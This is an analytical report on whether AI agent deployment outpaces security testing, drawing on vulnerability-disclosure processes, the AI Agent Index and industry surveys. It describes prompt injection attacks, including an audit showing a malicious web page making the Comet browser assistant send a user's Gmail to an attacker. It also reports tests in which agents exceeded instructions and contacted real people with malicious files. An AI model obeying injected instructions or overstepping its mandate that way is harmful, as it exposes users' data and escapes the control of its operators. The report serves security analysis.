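# AI agents, the speed of deployment and the pace of security work: do vulnerability disclosures show a widening gap?

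## What the claim means and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. By early 2026, companies had moved many agents from trials into daily business, where they handle customer data and execute transactions. Many security researchers and companies say that agents were deployed faster than their security was examined. They often add that this gap is widening, and cite the growing number of published software vulnerabilities as evidence.

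That last step is the hard one to check. "The gap" can mean several things, and they can move in opposite directions over the same period. Vulnerabilities are also published through a process with its own rules and delays, so a count of them depends on how many people looked and which vulnerabilities the rules allow to be listed, as well as on how insecure the software is.

### Why tools make the difference

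The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum divides an agent into layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the "harness" (roughly, the software that runs the model and passes its requests on) and the tools. Much of this is ordinary software, so an agent can have the same flaws as other software.

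The new risk comes from connecting the model to the tools. When a chatbot produces a wrong command, a person has to run it before it does any harm, but an agent with a shell runs the command itself. An agent's mistake can cause any of the three kinds of loss that security engineers distinguish. It can email customer records to a stranger (confidentiality), overwrite an account (integrity) or delete a database that a service depends on (availability).

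The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of types of software weakness kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has an entry for products that use a generative AI component whose outputs nobody can directly control and that fail to check those outputs against their security policy. Another entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads and the model processes that text as an instruction.

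But an agent with too much access can do damage during its normal work, without any attacker. Vulnerability lists exist to record flaws that somebody could exploit, so they may miss this kind of damage.

### The claim as its proponents make it

A 2026 briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium is a fair example of the argument. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), the briefing documents a large gap between what agents can do and what security teams can observe or control. The consortium, which shares its name with a framework of technical controls for AI agents, drew on Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and more than 40 security executives.

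The supporting figures come from surveys. Eighty percent of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems, while only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents may do, which tools they use and what data they reach. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 64% of companies with an annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. The briefing's contributors also find existing governance frameworks too general. Help Net Security explains that these frameworks call for risk committees and documentation but lack the specific controls agents need, such as checks on the parameters an agent passes to a tool.

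These figures are decent evidence that many companies have poor control over their agents. They are much weaker evidence of a trend, since none comes with an earlier figure for comparison. Some are not about agents, such as the 63% of AI-using employees who pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab, told Help Net Security that the field is too young for controlled comparisons of incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those with broader governance. Koyejo also co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying such controls, so he has some stake in the problem he describes.

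### Four things "the gap" can mean

Agents supposedly lack security maturity, which is the extent to which people have tested a system's security, fixed its known flaws and prepared its operators to detect and handle attacks. A gap between deployment and maturity could show up in at least four places.

The gap could mean the time between a product's release and the first independent test of its security, or the share of systems that someone tested before putting them to use. Some people mean the backlog of reported flaws that developers have not yet fixed, and others mean the damage that attackers do by exploiting flaws. These measures are only loosely connected. A product can go a year without a test and come to no harm because no attacker took an interest, while another can suffer a serious attack the week after a competent review.

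Even one of these measures can give two answers. Take an invented population of agents:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed systems | 100 | 400 |
| Tested systems | 40 | 200 |
| Untested systems | 60 | 200 |
| Untested share | 60% | 50% |

Whether the gap has widened depends on whether it is measured by the number of untested systems or by their share of all systems. The number rose by 140, because companies added 300 systems and testers covered only 160 more, so an attacker has more to choose from. Yet a customer who picks a system at random is now less likely to get an untested one, because testing grew fivefold and deployment only fourfold. To hold the number of untested systems at 60, testers would have had to cover 340 systems in the second year, more than eight times as many as in the first.

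Now suppose that every tested system yields two published vulnerabilities. If testers examine 200 systems instead of 40, the total rises from 80 to 400, even though the systems are no less secure than the earlier ones. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that security had become five times worse. Because disclosures depend on testing, they can rise while the gap narrows by one measure and widens by another.

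### How a flaw gets into the record

The standard public list of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which dates from 1999. MITRE maintains it with sponsorship from the US government, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *CVEs and the NVD Process*.

Suppose a researcher finds that a coding agent installed on users' computers passes part of the model's output to the command shell without checking it. The researcher reports this to the maker and asks for a CVE identifier. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one, and many software makers are CNAs for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the maker, the first opportunity to assign the identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not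 respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, find another CNA to assign the identifier. If the maker is not a CNA and will not cooperate, the researcher can apply to MITRE, which acts as a CNA of last resort.

Somebody then has to judge whether the flaw counts. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Unchecked output to a shell would easily qualify, and a CNA may not turn a case down merely because the product uses AI. Other cases are less clear:

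- CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. A company that gives its agent far too much access will therefore normally generate no CVE when the agent wrecks something.
- The ability to get round an inherently imperfect detector should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the particular implementation has a flaw. A filter that catches most injected instructions and misses some could well fall under this rule.
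- CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which leaves out agents that companies build for their own use.
- If several products are vulnerable because they rely on the same specification, each faulty product gets its own identifier where a secure way of using the specification exists. Where none exists, they all share one. So a design problem that affects fifty products can add fifty entries to the list or a single entry, and the worse problem may be the one that adds the single entry.

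After the CNA reserves an identifier, the maker often gets time to prepare a fix before the flaw is disclosed, though the CVE Program does not require this. After disclosure, the CNA should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. The record names at least one affected product, gives the type or cause of the flaw if the CNA can determine it, and links to a public source. The record need not wait for a fix, and the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign identifiers whether or not one is available.

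The record usually reaches the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, within an hour. Analysts there can add a CWE type, a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected versions, which companies use to check automatically whether they are affected. NIST once aimed to do this for every record. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would concentrate on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses, and software that a US executive order classes as critical. Other records still appear in the database, but most will wait indefinitely for the extra data. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the list had passed 100,000 new entries for the year by mid-November. NIST also calls its queue a backlog, but this backlog consists of records awaiting analysis,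 and developers may have fixed the underlying flaws long ago.

When the maker of the coding agent releases a patch, users aren't protected until it is installed. If the agent runs only on the maker's own servers, the maker can release and install the patch at the same time. Even then, an intruder may already have got in. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a patching directive that requires federal agencies, in certain situations, to check for intrusions that happened before the patch was installed (CISA, 2026). Among the exploited vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck tracks, 28.93% of those for 2025 had reports of exploitation on or before the day the CVE record appeared, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the figure was 23.43%.

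### Severity, likelihood and known exploitation

Defenders can't fix every flaw at once, so they rank them, and these rankings are often cited in arguments about AI security. The best-known system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. In its recent versions, a score of 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk." The base score describes the flaw itself, and leaves out whether anyone is attacking it and how much a given organisation depends on the product. A score can also be high because information is missing. When a maker publishes a vulnerability with no details, NIST's analysts assume the worst and score it 10.0. An average of CVSS scores for AI products is therefore an unreliable guide to how much danger they pose.

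The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability within 30 days, using a statistical model with about 1,400 signals, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Empirical Security, which trains the model, released a fifth version in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 on the company's own test, up from 0.514 for the old one, where guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. The company has an interest in the comparison, but its criticism of severity scores seems right, because fixing everything rated CVSS 7.0 or above would mean fixing more than half of all published CVEs, and attackers exploit only a small fraction of those. It is less certain that EPSS does as well on agents, since there is little history of attacks on them for a model to learn from.

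CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that have already been used in attacks. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, CISA counts failed attempts and attacks on decoy systems as exploitation, but excludes scanning and researchers' demonstrations. A KEV entry therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but not that anyone suffered a loss. Absence from the catalogue shows even less, because an attack that works by prompt injection may have no CVE and no clear remedy, and would then be left out however often it succeeded.

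The public record covers some of the four meanings of the gap better than others. It helps somewhat with the delay, because a product's first CVE gives a date by which someone had found a flaw. It shows only part of the backlog, because it omits flaws that finders have reported privately but nobody has yet published. KEV gives a rough minimum for exploitation, but not for its cost. CVE data are nearly useless for estimating the share of systems tested before use, because a system that passed a thorough test and one that nobody ever examined both leave no entry.

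### Structural and temporary gaps

If there is a gap by one of these measures, its cause still matters. The gap is temporary if developers would close it as they gained experience and spent more on security, and structural if its causes would persist anyway.

The most plausible structural cause is that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from the data they read. Another plausible cause is that AI components change constantly while existing controls assume static assets, as Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the software company Databricks, pointed out to Help Net Security. If a new model or a reworded prompt can change an agent's behaviour, a test covers only the version tested, and testers have to repeat their work as the agent changes.

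Many remedies, however, are familiar. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, argued that short-lived credentials and narrow permissions had already limited the damage from intrusions in cloud computing, and that agents "simply cannot access what they were never granted." Narrow permissions would work even if an attacker misled the model, but they also make an agent less useful, and customers may not accept that trade-off. Retesting may also come to require less computation. Koyejo's lab reported that automating the choice of attacks reduced the computation needed for its tests by 42 to 58% compared with naive approaches.

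If the gap is structural, the same type of weakness should return after repeated fixes, in products from experienced and well-funded developers, and delays should be no shorter for new products than for old ones. If it is temporary, developers should stop making a given mistake, fixes should arrive sooner, and independent tests should take place closer to release. CWE types help distinguish weaknesses specific to agents from older ones. A missing check on a shell command, for example, is an old error with a known fix, so finding it in an agent shows little about agents as such.

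A short series of figures can mislead. If deployment in the invented example kept growing fourfold each year and testing fivefold, the number of untested systems would rise from 200 to 600 and then to 1,400. The year after, it would fall to 600, or only about 2% of all systems. Anyone who stopped counting at 1,400 would have seen the gap widen for three straight years, even though it was about to close.

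For a single product, the useful evidence consists of six dates: release, wide adoption, the first independent security analysis, the first CVE, the fix and the first known exploitation. The delay is the time from release to the first independent analysis, and the adoption date gives some idea of how many people relied on the product in the meantime. These dates can mislead. "Wide adoption" has no natural threshold. The first CVE is usually published some time after the vulnerability is discovered, and the fix is dated from the patch's release, though users may install it later or never. Companies often keep the tests they commission private, so an earlier analysis may exist and the true delay may be shorter than it appears. Exploitation may also have begun before anyone noticed and reported it.

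## What the makers of thirty deployed agents disclose about testing

CVE records cannot show how many agents were tested before release, so the nearest substitute is what developers have publicly disclosed about their own testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collected these disclosures for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. When the Index came out in February 2026, its lead author, Leon Staufer, said it revealed a "widening gap" between the pace of deployment and the pace of safety evaluation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The Index does show that developers disclose little, but it is less clear whether it shows a gap in testing, or that such a gap is widening.

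### How the researchers chose the agents

Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidates, then applied three sets of criteria. First, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle more than one narrow kind of task. Second, it had to be significant, either through public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub) or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, had signed certain safety commitments, or belonged to certain industry groups. Third, the public had to be able to use it off the shelf for general purposes, which ruled out companies' internal agents and tools that only write code.

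Of the 30 products selected, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, and five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents and sometimes tried a demo, but ran no security tests. "None found" therefore means they found no public information. They had a separate label, "None", for confirmed absence.

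The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that only 23% had replied by publication, and that only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The Index therefore mostly reflects what researchers could find from outside the companies.

### What the developers had published

Staufer and colleagues found four agents with their own system card, a formal document on the agent's safety and evaluation: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is slightly generous, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not listed under its own name among the 30 products, and the evaluations in Claude Code's entry come from the card for Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two dedicated cards.

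For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers had published no internal safety results. For 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Of the other seven, the paper names only three with documented third-party tests (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). It doesn't account for the remaining four, probably because their developers mention a test but say little about it. HubSpot's Breeze agents may be one of these. The firm PacketLabs performed a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, but HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results.

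The Index grades autonomy by the role left to the user, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. According to its website, 13 agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and four of them disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Those are the same four that have system cards, so none of the other 17 agents disclosed such an evaluation. Disclosure is therefore more common among the highly autonomous agents, presumably because the largest AI companies make several of them, but nine of the 13 have no published evaluation. Comet must be one of the nine, since the Index places it at levels 4 to 5 and found no evaluation of it.

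Much of this concerns safety broadly, and only part of it concerns security. The large AI companies' system cards cover catastrophic misuse and whether a model behaves as intended. The makers of enterprise platforms tend to cite standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages data and security in general. A company could do well on both and still sell an agent that an attacker can take over through a malicious web page.

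Disclosure is better, though still limited, for the measures that bear most directly on attacks. Developers document sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment to contain damage, for nine of the 30 agents. Twice as many, 18, have a bug bounty or another programme through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Developers describe defences against prompt injection for seven consumer products, and nine agents have no documented guardrails of any kind.

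The paper also counts 135 of 240 safety fields as empty, which overstates the problem somewhat. One of the eight safety fields records benchmark scores, which may only measure how capable an agent is. Another records known incidents, and it may be empty because none are known. The paper lists eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, while the University of Cambridge release gives five. Their figures for internal results and third-party tests agree.

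### Why testing the model is not enough

Many developers would answer that they, or their supplier, had tested the underlying model. The safety information in the AI Agent Index entry for ordinary ChatGPT, for example, comes from the documentation of GPT-5. Testing the model is useful because an agent is harder to attack if its model ignores injected instructions. But the harm an attacker can do also depends on the agent's tools, its memory and the accounts it can access, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

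OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model connected to a remote browser, a terminal, and outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages and then measured how often it did. In the hardest published test, where an attack could succeed only if the agent fetched the private data, the model resisted 67% of the time. The card notes that these results cover the model's behaviour and not the full set of defences.

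OpenAI also added monitors and filters, restricted what the terminal could request from the internet, and had the agent ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. When the agent is logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account, it pauses if the user stops paying attention. OpenAI switched off memory at launch so that an attacker could not extract data from it.

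Suppose the model fails anyway and follows an injected instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent with no memory and no connected accounts has little to send. One connected to the user's Google Drive may have a great deal, though a filter or a request for confirmation could still stop the transfer. A test of the model would score both cases the same, because the model makes the same mistake. A customer therefore can't infer from the 67% what share of attacks the product would stop. The added defences may catch many of the attacks that get past the model, but a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until one works.

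The product can also change after the test. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the limits on memory and the terminal. If it loosened them, a successful attack would do more damage, but the model's scores would stay the same. The card, from July 2025, covers a model in the same family as OpenAI's o3, but by the end of that year the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry listed GPT-5.1 and other models as the ones available. One of the best-documented agents in the Index had apparently changed models since OpenAI tested it.

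Enterprise platforms raise a different problem because the customer finishes building the agent. HubSpot can test Breeze's templates and default settings, but it cannot foresee every use. Only the customer can test the finished agent with its real data and permissions, though it cannot inspect the underlying model. The Index does not cover any checks customers run before adopting an agent.

Independent testers don't always examine the product that customers use, either. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as agents. It gave them internet access and disabled the developers' cybersafety filters to measure their maximum capabilities, Scientific American reported. Some agents went beyond their instructions, including by contacting real people with malicious files. The tests provide important evidence of what such models can do with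 tools, but little evidence of how well the shipped products, with their filters on, would resist an attacker.

One remedy would be to publish the agent's configuration with the test result. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that practitioners want "agent cards" listing an agent's tools, its level of autonomy and evidence of least privilege, meaning the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. Attaching a test result to such a card would at least show which version of the agent the testers examined.

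### Comparing the two editions

The 2025 Index had a predecessor. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. Set side by side, the two editions seem to show that disclosure improved:

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
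| Published internal safety evaluations or results | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Some public information on external testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |
| Response rate from developers | 36% | 23% |

The share of agents with internal results more than doubled, while the number of such agents stayed at five. Neither figure shows a trend, because the researchers changed both the sample and the questions.

The first edition included 18 academic projects and many small products. Casper and colleagues found that most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 2025 criteria favour that kind of developer. If all five systems with internal evaluations in the first edition came from companies, dropping the academic projects would have raised the share of systems with such evaluations from 5 in 67 (7%) to 5 in 49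 (10%), without any developer publishing anything new. Dropping the small companies' products would probably have raised it further.

The questions changed almost as much. Of the fields in the 2025 edition, nine carried over unaltered, 16 were new and 16 were reworked from old ones. The first edition also included a few systems that their makers had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. The later rules would exclude these systems. Staufer and colleagues describe their edition as "a revision rather than a reiteration" of the first.

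The Index has some evidence on the pace of deployment, since developers released 24 of the 30 agents, or gave them major agentic updates, in 2024 and 2025. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any list of products in current use will lean towards recent ones. The Index has no usable data over time on the pace of evaluation. Staufer may well be right that the gap between deployment and evaluation is widening, but he would need to apply the same criteria and questions in at least two years to show it. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

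Developers could also disclose more without testing better. Casper and colleagues worried that developers might game an index through superficial, selective disclosure, and partly for that reason chose not to turn theirs into a scorecard.

### Tests that developers kept private

The main objection to using the Index as evidence about security is that a company can test its product thoroughly and publish nothing. Both editions acknowledge this, and Comet shows that it happens.

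Perplexity released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists "None found" for internal safety results, third-party testing and sandboxing. However, Perplexity had hired the security company Trail of Bits, which audited the browser in April 2025 and described the work in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers first mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers through the assistant's tools. They then showed that a malicious page could make the assistant take the user's emails from Gmail and send them to an attacker, when the user had only asked for a summary of the page. The audit tested Comet as an agent, because the attack depended on the assistant's control of a browser already logged in to Gmail.

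Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, the day Cambridge announced the Index's findings. The Index's entry for Comet was accurate about what was public at the cut-off, but it would have been wrong to infer that no outsider had tested Comet.

The audit doesn't show that Comet was secure at launch, however. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company find and close the gaps before release. But about a month after the release, Chaikin and Sahib reported another prompt injection flaw in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, a rival browser maker that was developing a similar assistant. Tom's Hardware reported that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's instructions, so a request for a summary could again lead the assistant to carry out an attacker's commands. Perplexity may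 have fixed the attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated without removing their common cause. Outsiders couldn't check, because the audit was private.

Comet also shows how much one undisclosed test can change the measured delay. The audit came about three months before release, but it was not on the public record at the end of 2025, so the first independent test appeared to have come about a month after release.

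The Index doesn't show how many other agents have had a similar audit. Outsiders have probably tested well over the seven in 30 with some public information about such testing, since companies have commercial reasons to keep it confidential. The companies' failure to correct their entries is only weak evidence that they had nothing to report, because the researchers asked for feedback on public information. The audits that are eventually published are unlikely to be typical, because a company has more reason to approve publication when it can say that it fixed the problems.

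Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. OpenAI says that several cybersecurity organisations tested ChatGPT Agent for prompt injection, and that it left out specific attacks to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. The Index entry's field for third-party testing mentions only SecureBio's work on biological risks, even though OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the prompt injection tests. OpenAI's reason justifies withholding the attacks, but not the date of a test, the version tested or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. Without those facts, a customer cannot distinguish a developer that tested its agent carefully from one that did not test it.

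## What companies report about adopting and checking agents

A company that buys an agent can test it before using it, regardless of what the developer has published about its own tests. Evidence on whether companies do this comes mostly from surveys. The World Economic Forum asked organisations two years running whether they had a process for such checks, and the share that did rose sharply. This is the best evidence against a widening gap, though the question covered AI tools in general rather than agents specifically.

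### How many agents are in use

Consumer agents can spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Brave's researchers reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser about a month after its release. If outsiders had taken as long to report a similar flaw in Muse, nearly 7 million people would already have had accounts, assuming an even pace of sign-ups. But people with accounts may not use Muse regularly, and Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in quoting a large number.

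OpenAI released its competing agents, called Dots, in stages. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans and opened them on 2 December to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). This gave the company two to three months to find faults while fewer people were exposed to them, although it may have waited for other reasons, such as the cost of running the agents.

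Business use is harder to measure because the figures depend so much on what counts as having an agent. Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026) reports that only 5% of organisations were using agents in real work and not just in trials. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) reports that more than half of the organisations building with AI had deployed agent frameworks (software for building agents) with cloud permissions and without guardrails. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that half of the organisations in an IBM study of data breaches were using AI agents to hunt for threats.

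These figures may all be right. Orca left out organisations that build nothing with AI, and a company can install a framework without relying on the result. IBM studied companies that had suffered a breach, which have more reason than most to hunt for threats. But none of the three figures has an earlier one to compare it with, so they can't show how fast adoption grew.

Internet scans don't depend on what survey respondents mean by "agent", and they are easy to repeat. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reported that Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, had found 63% more exposed AI-related infrastructure than nine months earlier. That growth is rapid, but the count covers much more than agents. It can rise because companies run more AI systems or because they carelessly leave more of them reachable from outside. It also excludes agents that companies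 keep on internal networks.

### Checks before deployment

For its annual security survey, the Forum asked whether each respondent's organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The wording was identical in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) and in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), but the sample changed:

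| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey dates | 2 September to 11 October 2024 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 |
| Qualified respondents | 321 | 804 |
| Has a process | 37% | 64% |
| Has no process | 63% | 36% |

Chance alone can't explain a rise of 27 percentage points. With random samples, chance would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about six points. But the World Economic Forum's samples were not random. It collected answers from executives, academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders, and at least 483 of the 804 people in the later sample were not in the earlier one. The new respondents may have worked for organisations that were already more careful.

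Large organisations check more often, but a shift towards them in the later sample can't account for the whole rise. In the 2025 edition, 31% of small organisations had a process, compared with 46% of medium-sized ones and 59% of large ones. If every respondent to the 2026 edition had come from a large organisation, and large organisations had not improved, the result would have been about 59%, which is still below the actual 64%. A change in the mix of countries or industries could have contributed, but many organisations probably did introduce checks during that year.

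It is less clear how much these checks improve the security of agents. "AI tools" could mean a chatbot or a program that sorts invoices. A "process" could be anything from a form that the supplier fills in to a month of attempted attacks. An organisation may also skip its process when a department is in a hurry. The World Economic Forum found that 40% of organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. The 40% is probably the more relevant figure for agents, because they can change after testing.

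The share of organisations without a process for checking tools fell from 63% to 36%, but the number of unchecked tools may well have grown, which would mean the gap widened by that measure. Assuming organisations with and without a process deploy tools at similar rates, the number of unchecked tools grew if the total rose by more than 75% over the year, which is quite possible. Censys measured growth in exposed infrastructure equivalent to about 92% a year, although it did so a year later and was not counting tools.

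The survey ended in October 2025, about a year before Muse and Dots reached consumers. It can't show whether checks kept up with the agents that companies adopted in 2026.

In the same survey, 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased, a larger share than for any other risk. The Forum reports this as 87% identifying AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but respondents judged only whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same, not which was growing fastest. The result is compatible with the rise in checks, although it seems to support the opposite conclusion. People who start examining their AI tools will probably find problems they had not known about, and worry more as a result.

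### Plans and readiness

One of the most quoted pairs of figures on agents comes from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. At the start of 2025, 83% of the organisations Cisco surveyed had planned to deploy agents in their business, but only 29% felt truly ready to do so securely (Cisco, 2026). More than a year later, the announcement for Cisco's webinar *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026) gave both figures in the present tense and described them as "a widening gap" between ambition and readiness.

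Between 54% and 71% of organisations planned to deploy agents but did not feel ready to secure them. The share is 54% if all of the 29% that felt ready were among the 83% with plans. It is 71% if all of the 17% without plans felt ready, because only 12% would then have had both plans and confidence. Since these figures cover plans and confidence, they don't show how many organisations were deploying agents they could not secure.

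But these organisations had only planned to deploy. A company that intends to introduce an agent next year and has not yet worked out how to secure it would give these same two answers, and it would be behaving sensibly. It would be a problem if the company deployed the agent anyway. The infographic's 5% suggests that few had agents in full production. If that figure applied to the same organisations, at most 5% of them could have had agents in full production without feeling ready, though more may have been using them in limited production. Cisco presents security concerns as the reason the figure is so low. If so, the lack of readiness was holding deployment back, which is nearly the opposite of what the 83% and 29% are supposed to show.

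The two figures can't show that a gap is widening either, because Cisco measured both at the same time. Cisco would need to ask the same two questions again, and preferably add a third about agents already in use.

Answers about readiness also depend on who gives them. In Manifest Cyber's *Beyond the Black Box*, 80% of executives believed that their organisation's AI security was mature, but only 40% of security practitioners agreed. Reported maturity could therefore double between two surveys just because the second interviewed more executives. The Forum's question is less exposed to this problem because it is about whether a process exists, not how good people think it is. But a chief executive may know that there is a policy without knowing whether anyone follows it. The Forum's 2026 sample included 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers, who should be better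 placed to know.

Most of these figures come from organisations with a commercial interest in security. Manifest Cyber, Orca, Cisco and IBM sell security products, and the Forum produced its survey with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it probably affects which questions the organisations ask and which answers they put in the headline. Cisco, for example, cited the 83% in its webinar announcement but left out the 5%. The rise from 37% to 64% deserves somewhat more trust, because a seller of security services gains little from reporting that its customers are improving.

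### Missing access controls

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study examines companies that have had a data breach. In the 2025 edition, 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls, which determine who can use a system and what the system can reach (IBM, 2025). A year later, 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate controls, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026).

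The small improvement from 97% to 92% rests on few companies. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations, of which 13%, or 78, had AI incidents, and about 76 of those lacked the controls. If the 2026 edition included a similar number of AI incidents, 92% would be about 72 companies, and a difference of four could easily be chance.

These figures also don't show how common missing controls are among companies in general. All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered data breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Testing whether missing controls make an AI incident more likely would require the rate among similar companies that had no such incident. If nine in ten of those also lacked proper controls, the 92% would be almost no evidence that missing controls cause incidents. In the 2025 report, 63%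 of all 600 organisations had no AI governance policies, which suggests that poor oversight was widespread, but a company can have good access controls without a written policy, or have a policy that it hasn't put into practice.

IBM announced in 2025 that AI adoption was "greatly outpacing" AI security and governance. In the same press release, IBM said it was studying AI controls for the first time, so it had no earlier figure for comparison.

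However, more companies seem to be planning to spend on security. In 2025, 49% of breached organisations planned to invest in security. In the 2026 edition, Cybersecurity Dive reported, 85% planned to spend more on "security tools and governance". The 2026 wording looks broader, which may explain part of the increase, and a company that has just been breached will naturally promise to spend more. But if the two questions were at all similar, many more companies now intend to pay for the controls they lack.

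Money may not be the main obstacle, though. Orca Security wrote that the controls for AI systems already exist, and that companies still skip basic measures such as least privilege "for speed". This suggests the gap is temporary, because companies could close much of it with tools they can already buy. But Orca calls the problems "structural realities", and that view is plausible too. If the company that deploys first wins the customers, experience alone won't persuade its rivals to slow down.

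### Known flaws at AI suppliers

Black Kite (2026), a company that rates the security of suppliers, scanned AI suppliers from outside for its *2026 AI Supply Chain Report*, instead of relying on what people say about their own organisations, as surveys do. Hinton (2026) reports in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* that Black Kite examined 18,160 companies with AI at the core of their product and flagged at least one critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200.

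Reports on other companies give figures higher than one in three. Black Kite's *2026 Third-Party Breach Report* (2026) found critical vulnerabilities at 53.77% of roughly 200,000 organisations that Black Kite monitors. Among the 50 vendors most widely shared by the world's largest companies, the rate was 84%. The software company Datadog (2026) found at least one known exploitable vulnerability in the deployed services of 87% of organisations.

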